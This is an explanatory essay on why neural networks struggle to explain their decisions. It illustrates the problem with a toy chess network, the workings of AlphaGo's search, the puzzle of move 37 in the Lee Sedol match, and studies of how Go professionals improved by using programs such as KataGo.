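# Why neural networks cannot explain their decisions to people: the AlphaGo match and the search for shared understanding

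## How a neural network reaches a decision, and what would count as explaining it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers. Networks now recognise photographs, translate, write computer code and play board games, often better than people do, but their outputs seldom come with a reason a person could use. The best-known case is from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, with moves that neither professionals nor the program's makers could explain at the time.

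Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes and to explain it in terms people understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to how networks are trained: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### From weights to a decision

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation named after the brain cell. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks, the activation is set to zero if the total is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Training usually starts with random weights. It compares the network's output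 with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Here is a toy network that makes one decision in chess: whether to trade queens. It has two inputs. The first is 1 if the player is ahead in material and 0 if not; the second is 1 if the player's own king is exposed and 0 if not. Chess teachers recommend a trade in both situations, since an extra piece counts for more on an emptier board and an exposed king has less to fear once the enemy queen is gone. Suppose that training has produced these weights:

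- neuron A = 0.8 × ahead + 0.8 × exposed
- neuron B = 2 × ahead + 2 × exposed − 2 (a negative total becomes 0)
- output = 1.25 × A − 1 × B

An output of 1 means "trade" and 0 means "keep the queens".

| Ahead | King exposed | A | B | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | trade |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | trade |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | keep |

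The last row is odd because the player has both textbook reasons to trade queens, but the network keeps them on. Neuron A contributes 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 and neuron B subtracts 2, so the total is 0. That is the complete calculation, but a chess player would learn nothing from it about when to trade queens. The training games may have contained a pattern that makes sense of the row, or only an accident, and the weights would look the same either way.

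An observer cannot work out the calculation from the decisions either. A second network could compute A as 0.5 × ahead − 0.5 × exposed and B as −4 × ahead + 4 × exposed, turn negative totals into 0 as before, and output 2 × A + 0.25 × B. It would make the same four decisions, so an opponent could not tell it from the original. But the original counts how many of the two facts hold and cancels the total when it reaches two, while the second network uses one neuron to detect when only the first fact holds and another to detect when only the second does. A correct description of one calculation would therefore be false of the other.

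Even a single fixed network can support many readings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on this same pattern, which logicians call "exclusive or". It had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each, small enough for the team to list every candidate explanation. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly without the rest of the network. Each sub-network allowed, on average, about 536 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logical steps, which made 45,543 readings in all, most of them incompatible with one another. The count is weak evidence about large systems, because the network was so small and the number of readings fell when the team trained one network on several tasks at once. But the last layers of a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones,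 still contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

### Policy, value and tree search

A game-playing network does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes in a board position and gives two outputs, the policy and the value. The policy is a list of probabilities, one for each move, with higher probabilities for more promising moves. The value is a single number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

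AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. Starting from the current position, the program follows one line of moves and replies, preferring moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far and have had few visits. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network rates it, and the program adds that rating to the average for every move that led there. The program repeats this many thousands of times, then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. The decision therefore depends on both the network's weights and the search.

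### Three things people want from an explanation

An engineer looking for a fault wants to know the mechanism, the internal steps that actually produced the output. One can test a claim about mechanism by changing something inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example with Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model (a network that generates text). Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of activity that they had linked to Texas appeared before the answer, Austin. When they replaced this pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the claim about Texas had been wrong, the swap should have failed. The test was laborious, and the researchers needed a substitute network, trained to imitate the original, to find the patterns.

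People surprised by a decision usually want less than that. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work in philosophy and psychology, they ask "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what they expected. The answer is called a contrastive explanation. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. The explanation depends on Q. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The toy network's decision does have a thin explanation of this sort, which is that it would have traded if the king had been safe. But this makes the decision more puzzling, because an exposed king is supposed to be a reason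 for trading.

A student wants a lesson to use in the next game. The same review treats learning as the main function of explanation, and the natural test is to give the explanation to learners and see whether they do better on new cases. A lesson such as "Put your knights near the centre" can help a beginner without describing how a program chose a particular move. It is closer to what the review calls a justification, which shows that a decision is good without showing how anyone reached it.

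### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the decision. A commentator could write that the toy network kept the queens because a player with extra material and an unsafe king should counterattack. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because neither of the network's neurons represents a counterattack.

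An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. In the magazine Nautilus, Aaron Bornstein described a network that answered questions about photographs by inspecting one small patch at a time. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture instead of searching for a window, and stopped if it found a bed. It apparently did this because windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms in the training pictures. "There is a bed" would be a fairly faithful explanation of the answer, but few people would accept it as a reason.

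An explanation can match a program's decisions and still misdescribe how the program reached them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal record but not race. Since race correlates with both in the American data, a second model built on race could imitate the predictions quite well, but it would yield the false explanation that the software flagged someone for being black.

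Readers also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by judging how good it seems. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would perform better, although the highlighted words had played no part in its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and ask for ways to measure how faithful each one is. Researchers still have not agreed on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary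 between tasks and models. The fluency of a language model's explanation of its own answer is therefore evidence only that the explanation is plausible.

### Why networks rarely supply reasons

Training does not ask for them. AlphaZero learned by self-play, that is, from games against itself, and after these games the procedure adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

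Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted, so the first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second term pulls the policy p towards π, the probabilities that the search gave to the moves. In the last term, θ stands for all the weights, and c sets how strongly training penalises large ones. No term measures whether a move can be explained, so a network that won for reasons nobody could follow would score as well as one that won for textbook reasons.

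What the network learns is also spread across many weights. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs, has over 60 million, and the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Bornstein that understanding it would mean having some understanding of all those numbers. Examining neurons one at a time is of limited help because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains. The usual hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, which works because most features are inactive for any given input. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), many components in many layers of a language model work together to carry out a skill such as recalling a fact.

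Explaining a network's decisions may also require new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that networks divide up the world differently from people. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified. Barez and colleagues likewise define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. It is less certain how serious this obstacle is. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in ordinary words may always be possible, but they object that it would be too cumbersome to use.

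In games, a program's decision depends partly on its search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and had a minute per move in its matches, enough for about 4.8 million positions. At one position a second, reciting them would take almost eight weeks. Programs without neural networks have the same difficulty. Stockfish, AlphaZero's opponent, at the time rated positions by adding up features that people had designed, such as material and king safety. Anyone could read that sum, but Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second. Search can still supply a good contrastive reason. If the rejected move loses the queen by force in three moves, the program can show those moves. But if two moves differ only in the values that a network gives to quiet positions far down the tree, explaining the choice again requires explaining the network's weights.

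### The objection from tacit knowledge

People often fail this standard too. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Skill of this kind, such as riding a bicycle, is called tacit knowledge. If a Go master cannot fully explain why a move is right, it seems unfair to demand that a program do so.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts' explanations of their own decisions fall short. An earlier study had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors and produced a three-step guide to answering pupils' mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 tutoring exchanges that included experts' replies and had it write a guide based on those replies. Novices then answered new mistakes, and their answers were scored from 0 to 10. They scored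 0.84 points below the experts without a guide and 0.43 points below with the guide from the interviews. With GPT-4o's guide, the gap disappeared. Replies written with GPT-4o's guide were more caring than those written with the interview guide, but the two did not differ measurably in usefulness.

The experts had left something out, but the gap was still half the size with what they did say. Some of what they left out was easy to put into words, such as the step in the better guide about acknowledging the pupil's effort. This is in tension with the argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) that tacit skill depends on many continuously varying quantities at once, so no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture it. That may well be true of balancing on a bicycle, but in tutoring at least part of the knowledge could be stated and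 just hadn't been.

The objection therefore applies to the demand for a complete account, but not a partial one. A Go teacher can give a partial account by naming a weakness, answering "why not there?" and trying again when the pupil doesn't understand. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from the European-funded research project REINS, contrasts people, who can discuss Go and write down what they know, with AlphaGo, whose knowledge is entirely implicit. The post also claims that the only way to extract such knowledge is to play against the machine. That was too strong, since researchers have since taught chess grandmasters ideas they found inside AlphaZero.

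### The objection that readable models would do

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by choosing a different program. Her 2018 paper compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its error rates are similar on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, so this comparison alone does not show that short rules can match a neural network. Rudin claims more broadly that they often can when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as age or income. Rudin (2025) gives a reason in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect,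 and the Occam Dilemma*: when outcomes are partly random, many different models are about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple.

A hospital case in Bornstein's article shows why readable models are useful. A team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. One model produced readable rules, including one to send home patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma had done well in the records because the hospital put them in intensive care. Doctors caught the error because they could read the rule. The neural networks had very probably learned the same pattern, but nobody would have seen it in them. However, they were right more often than any other method, including the readable model.

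Rudin acknowledges that the argument does not extend to vision and language, where the input determines the right answer and complex networks dominate. Chess and Go are similar, since their rules leave nothing to luck. Stockfish, whose evaluation people can read, won none of its 100 games against AlphaZero. People who want to learn from the strongest players of these games therefore have to deal with networks, and another of Rudin's points applies here. An explanation that matched the network in every case could replace it, so an explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong in some cases.

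## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie: what nobody could explain

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who surrounds an enemy group takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, counting both stones and the empty points they enclose. Black moves first, and in the match against Lee, White received 7.5 points to compensate for moving second.

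Players number the lines from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line helps secure territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth line gives up some of that territory for more influence over the centre. Much of the opening involves trading territory against influence.

Dean (2026) estimates in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the tree of possible Go games has roughly 10^360 positions, based on about 150 moves with about 250 options each. Chess is also too big to search completely, but a chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, and Go has no such shortcut. Go players judge shapes instead. They call groups of stones "light" or "heavy" and speak of *aji*, the possibilities a position still holds for later. Programmers found these ideas much harder to capture than the rules, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Plaat (2026)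 writes in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought beating the best professionals would take at least another ten years.

### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind first trained a 13-layer network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

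Next, they made a copy of the network and improved it by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made every move the copy had played in that game slightly more probable, and after a loss, slightly less. A bad move in a won game therefore became more probable along with the good ones, and only averaging over more than a million games separated the two. The improved policy beat the imitation policy in over 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11%.

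The third part was the value network, which predicts the winner from a position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-play policy produce 30 million new games and took one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

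AlphaGo joined these parts in the kind of Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero later used. At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(all visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average rating of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the probability the policy gives the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits the move more often. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo rates each new position using both the value network's forecast and the result of a rollout, in which a cruder policy plays the game to the end, taking two millionths of a second per move. AlphaGo gave the two equal weight, and this mixture won at least 95% of its games against versions that used other combinations.

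AlphaGo took the probabilities P from the imitation policy, although the self-play policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better this way, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play policy concentrates on the one it rates best. So a network trained to imitate people proposed the moves, and AlphaGo chose among them using ratings based on self-play and rollouts.

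In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap before.

### The match in Seoul

Lee recalled in *8 years later*, an essay for Google's blog, that he had expected to win easily. He based this on AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, who was far below his own level. He predicted five wins, or four on a bad day. The version of AlphaGo he played in March 2016 had a similar design but was much stronger.

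AlphaGo won the first game after a close fight. In the second it played black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun explained in 2026 that a shoulder hit is meant to hold back the opponent's strength before it grows. The opponent usually extends along the side underneath, which earns territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in an interview that players learn very young to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which offers the opponent more territory than players thought the wall was worth.

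Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional (the highest rank), was commentating in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he took it for an input error. The move also puzzled DeepMind's own staff. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes Silver's account and one by Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo and watched from the London office. Lucas Baker, a colleague who was explaining the games to the others there, stopped short at move 37, then tried to work out aloud why the program had chosen it. Lanctot remembers that many people in the room could not explain it and spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

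Fan Hui, who was helping DeepMind by then, called the move beautiful and said no human would play it, according to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of neural networks. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply by Dean's account and nearly 15 by others. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move had convinced him it was creative.

AlphaGo won the game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, quotes professionals on every game except the first. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk put this defeat down to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had used up his two hours and was playing in one-minute countdowns. Yoo did not mention move 37.

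AlphaGo's third win decided the match. In game 4 it was ahead until Lee, playing White, placed move 78 between two black stones. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that Silver cancelled the next day's plans so the team could look for a bug, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, said the bug had been Lee's ingenious move.

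Ruling out a programming error did not explain why AlphaGo went wrong. David Ormerod, a Go writer, suspected a known weakness of tree search, which saves time by searching unlikely-looking moves less and so can miss one that turns out to be decisive. Google DeepMind puts the probability of move 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37, which fits Ormerod's account. But Ormerod wrote before any analysis from AlphaGo was available, and the value network may also have misjudged the positions that followed.

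In the last game AlphaGo played another move, the 48th, that looked wrong. Redmond compared it to the mistake in game 4, while Hassabis wrote that it could have been a mistake or a creative new idea. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but this did not show that the move was good, since a program can win in spite of a bad move. Without knowing AlphaGo's reasons, the commentators could not reliably tell its inventions from its errors. Hassabis seems to have had some of the same difficulty. In *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo*, his post after the final game, he wrote that the team would spend the next few weeks studying the games in detail.

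### What "one in 10,000" means

Many retellings say move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, without saying by whom. Neuron Makers calls the figure the program's estimate for a human professional. Dean explains more precisely that it comes from the imitation policy, so it estimates how likely a strong human like those in the training games was to play there. It does not measure AlphaGo's confidence in the move or the probability that AlphaGo would choose it.

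By move 37, about 325 points on the board were still empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked AlphaGo's move about once in 325 tries. The imitation policy rated a strong human roughly thirty times less likely to play it. In effect, the network had learned that good players avoid the move. It is hard to check whether the true probability for a strong human is nearer 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 50,000, because that would take thousands of games through very similar positions.

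This makes the choice look odd, since the search relied on the imitation policy to suggest moves. But the search can still choose an unlikely move. Suppose c is 5 and the search has visited the current position 10,000 times. Half of those visits went to a move that people often play, and none went to the unlikely one. An unvisited move starts with a Q of 0.

| | Favourite | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
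| Probability from the imitation policy (P) | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Visits so far | 5,000 | 0 |
| Average rating (Q) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Bonus | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The outsider now has the higher total, so the search tries it. If the resulting position gets a poor rating, Q falls below zero and the search goes back to the favourite. If the position gets 0.06, the total rises to 0.085 and the search returns to the outsider. After a hundred visits the bonus has almost vanished, but the outsider's average rating of 0.06 still beats the favourite's 0.04. The search keeps returning to the outsider until it has the most visits, and the program plays it. A low probability delays a move and may keep a short search from trying it at all, but it no longer counts against the move after many visits.

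AlphaGo played move 37 because its search rated the positions that followed higher than those after the moves people would have made. This correctly explains the choice at the level of the search, but it doesn't explain why the ratings were higher.

### Ke Jie and games without a human player

AlphaGo's next official opponent was Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world. A stronger version, called Master, had already won all 60 of its online games against professionals. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0 (Hassabis, 2017, *Learning from first principles*). This win made it hard to attribute Lee's loss in Seoul to nerves or to his underestimating the machine.

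DeepMind later released games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and professionals found these even stranger. When a program plays a person, a commentator can follow one side's plans and, if the person loses, ask them what went wrong. When the program plays both sides, even the replies have no human reason behind them, and a move may prevent something that no human opponent would have tried.

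AlphaGo Zero, a version DeepMind also presented in 2017, learned without any human games. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver described how it discovered the standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that people had refined over centuries. It played them for a time, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals have since taken up many of the program's sequences. Because the program had already found and played the human patterns, ignorance of them does not explain why it changed. The record of its training shows when the change happened, but not why.

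### Who could not explain what

The claim that nobody could explain the move conflates at least three abilities: predicting the move, tracing how the program arrived at it, and giving a reason that a Go player could use.

Nobody is known to have predicted move 37. It surprised Lee, the commentators and the staff in London, and the imitation policy's figure suggests that it would have surprised other strong players too. However, a recent version of the policy network in KataGo, a free Go program stronger than AlphaGo, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, according to its main developer. The move is therefore an ordinary candidate for a network that learned from self-play. AlphaGo did need its search to get past the imitation policy's low estimate, but KataGo's estimate shows that, contrary to a common account, finding the move doesn't require calculating further than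 people can.

The engineers were in a much better position to trace the decision. They had written the program, which one of them calls "really a very, very simple program" in a documentary about the match, and they could inspect its search. Silver and colleagues had already published a record of the search for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui. It shows the value network's rating of the possible next positions, the separate averages from the value network and the rollouts, the imitation policy's probabilities, the share of visits that each move received, and the predicted line of play. Fan Hui didn't play the predicted reply, but in his comments after the game he preferred it to his own move. In this small way the trace was useful to a professional, who could examine the predicted reply on a board without knowing anything about networks.

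But the trace stops at the ratings. For any position in the tree, the engineers could read the value network's rating, say 0.06, and list every multiplication behind it, but they could not say which features of the position made the number high. Eric Jang, who comes from robotics, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had always found it mysterious how a network of ten layers could stand in for a simulation that goes so deep into the tree. His puzzle extends beyond move 37 and would remain even if the program had played only familiar moves.

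From early on, professionals had some reasons for the move that a Go player could use. They recognised it as a shoulder hit and saw that it limited White on one side of the board and strengthened Black in the centre. After the game, they could add that the centre had turned out well for Black. Some of AlphaGo's other habits are also easy to explain. Its training rewarded winning and ignored the margin, so it would prefer a 90% chance of winning by two points to an 85% chance of winning by fifty, and so a move that looks timid to a spectator may simply be safe. But in March 2016 the professionals could not settle the argument by explaining why the wall was worth more than the territory in this position, when everything they had learned suggested the opposite.

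Only a handful of AlphaGo's moves were hard to explain. Go Magic, a teaching site, describes its early play as often recognisably human, with established openings and cautious choices. Redmond and his colleagues explained hundreds of moves during the match without difficulty, although their explanations may not have reflected how the program chose those moves.

### Whether move 37 won the game

The best-known later explanation is that AlphaGo looked far ahead. In his tenth-anniversary post, *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. Silver likewise said the move made a pattern in the middle of the board that eventually won the game.

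Later programs evaluate the move as good, but their analysis does not support this story. KataGo's developer reports that the program's evaluation changes little at move 37 or over the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options of about the same quality. A Go player who ran the game through modern programs found that they rate move 37 as very good but not the best, and that KataGo would have answered it as Lee did.

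The flat evaluation is weaker evidence than it looks. A good move hardly ever raises a strong program's evaluation of a player's chances, because the evaluation already assumes good play. Even a brilliant move that was the only one to save a game would leave it unchanged. Black had other moves about as good, which is stronger evidence that the game did not depend on the fifth-line stone.

In hindsight, the stone played at move 37 may look more prophetic than it was. AlphaGo chose each later move with that stone on the board, so it favoured positions where the stone was useful. Had it played elsewhere, some other stone might have ended up in exactly the right place. The value network had learned to forecast winners, and it could rate the position highly because positions of this general kind had tended to go well for the player with the wall, without predicting the board a hundred moves later.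 Nothing published about AlphaGo's calculation shows that "it saw the ending" is a faithful explanation of move 37, though it is a plausible one.

KataGo is a different program from AlphaGo, with different weights, so its favorable evaluation is evidence that the move was good but reveals very little about why AlphaGo played it.

### Whether a real explanation exists

If several moves were about equally good, part of the mystery goes away. Asking why AlphaGo chose one move over another makes sense only if its choice was better. When the difference is tiny, the answer may be that AlphaGo's ratings happened to favour that move. This doesn't explain why professionals were wrong to believe that the fifth-line shoulder hit was plainly bad.

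In an online discussion, someone who had never played Go offered up to $100 for a thorough written explanation of move 37. As a test of the explanation, they hoped to study it for up to eight hours, then look at a set of similar positions, pick out those where such a move would be good, find the right point and give the reason. This is a much higher standard than sounding convincing, and an explanation that only described what happened in the game would fail it.

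The replies gave reasons to doubt that anyone could meet it. One Go player argued that all the existing explanations were stories made up after the event, which the next stronger program might overturn, and that the only way to understand such a move is to play a great deal. KataGo's developer argued more specifically that the sequences following move 37 are not complicated and contain no hidden tactic, and that a professional can see the shapes each would leave on the board. The difficulty lies in judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, given the rest of the board, and neither a person nor a program can settle that by calculation alone. The developer therefore expected that any practical verbal explanation would satisfy curiosity without conveying the judgement itself.

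The argument is persuasive about the kind of move this was, since a commentator could have quickly explained a threat to capture something by showing the capture. It is less persuasive about the limits of words, because a teacher can improve a pupil's judgement without passing on all of their own. "Fifth-line shoulder hits are not always too generous, so consider one when the centre is still open" is vague and would sometimes mislead, but it would at least prompt a player who had never considered the move to start looking at it. An experiment could determine whether such a hint, with a few dozen positions to practise on, would get a learner through the proposed test, but nobody in the discussion had tried one.

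The developer also thought that today's professionals may well have the intuition that was missing in 2016, mostly from practice with programs rather than from reasoning they could state. On that view, move 37 is like a move that a top professional would play but strong amateurs would never consider. Holloway's *AlphaGo* hints at how this intuition begins. Fan Hui told Hassabis that AlphaGo's play had freed his mind from tradition. It had shown him that something he had been taught to rule out could work, without giving him a reason for the move.

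## How Go professionals learned from programs that give no reasons

For about a year and a half after the match in Seoul, professionals who wanted to learn from AlphaGo could study only its moves, because DeepMind did not release the program. In October 2017, a free program of the same kind, Leela Zero, came out. Players could run it at home and enter any position, and they later did the same with KataGo.

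### What the screen shows

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes Lizzie, a study tool that displays the output of Go programs. A student loads a position, such as one from a game they just lost. Coloured circles mark the moves the program considers promising, and a number in each circle gives the probability of winning after that move. Lizzie also shows how the program expects play to continue. A student who prefers another move can try it and see how far the win probability drops and which reply causes the drop.

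KataGo also estimates the final margin in points. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *Go Lives* that this estimate made KataGo more useful for study than earlier programs, because people judge a game by counting points.

The program's continuation is enough to explain why a move is bad if it shows the move losing a group of stones. But if the continuation ends in a quiet position that the program rates two points worse, the student has to guess the reason, and the program can't check the guess.

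The numbers also don't measure how hard a position is for a person to play. Before three games against KataGo in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, put his chance of beating it at about 10%, according to Chosun Ilbo. He would start with a handicap that computer analysis rated as a 99% chance of winning. Both figures can be reasonable, because the 99% assumes that the player then plays about as well as the program.

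### How professionals study

A sequence of moves is the easiest thing to copy from a program. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) tracked corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, through almost 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Until 2017, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of each year's total. Their share then rose to as much as 37%, and the new favourite was a pattern professionals had almost never played before. Players also spent less time on these moves and more on the rest of the game, as one would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

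The strongest players converged the most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their moves, only players who already understand a great deal can work out how to follow up a new pattern. That is plausible, but the strongest players may also study more.

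Morse uses KataGo to test theories. For example, he might predict that playing a certain way will gain half a point, find that it loses three, and look for the reason before trying again. He used to need stronger players for this, and would probably have had to travel to Asia to find enough of them. Students can partly check a guessed reason this way, because a correct reason should also predict the program's ratings in similar positions.

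Players have inferred general lessons from many examples of the programs' moves. The main one, in Morse's view, is that a player can abandon any corner pattern partway through if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. Some professionals also disagree with the programs. Morse recalls that Shin Jin-seo, commenting on his own championship games, sometimes called KataGo's recommendation an error and defended a different move. At an April 2026 event covered by Asia Today, he said he used to be a fighting player and had tried to become more like the programs, but that nobody should give up their own style to do so.

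Players can also easily learn very little from the programs. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (September 2025), a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale describes fighting the temptation to stop thinking whenever the program is running. The same player's later essay, *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, describes students who click through the program's moves, find each one natural and never discover that they couldn't have found it themselves. One reader compared this to checking a proof, which is much easier than constructing one, but added that Go programs are worse because they give the answer without the proof.

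### Whether their play improved

Shin, Kim and Kim looked for improvement in 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had the program Leela Zero choose a move in the same position, then subtracted the win probability after the player's move from the win probability after the program's. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points. In the first 50 moves, the gap hardly changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves to study, and it clearly narrowed once they could run programs themselves. From move 51 to move 140, it stayed the same.

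South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and professionals who were serving when the programs appeared provided a comparison group because they had little chance to use them. These players did not improve, while players with access reduced their loss per move by 0.28 percentage points relative to them after October 2017. Military service alone does not seem to explain the difference, since players who served in 2015 kept up with the others. However, players who were away after 2017 also missed the new openings that their colleagues were showing one another, while a player who was away for a year in 2015 missed little.

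The paper concludes that professionals learned from the program's "reasoning process", which they could not see in AlphaGo's case. The evidence does not establish this. The new tools showed win probabilities and continuations, but they also supplied unlimited recommended moves, including moves for the student's own games. It is impossible to tell whether the recommendations or the added information helped without a group of players who saw only the recommendations.

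Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, extended the analysis to 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo as the judge and only the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each decision as

quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

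If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player's move scores 97. The average score stayed almost flat for 66 years, then rose by about 0.6 points after 2016 and 2017.

To measure novelty, the team found the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that first departed from the record at move 10 therefore scores 50. After AlphaGo, games departed from the record sooner, and the moves with which they did so became much better. The regression gives these averages, relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo:

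| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

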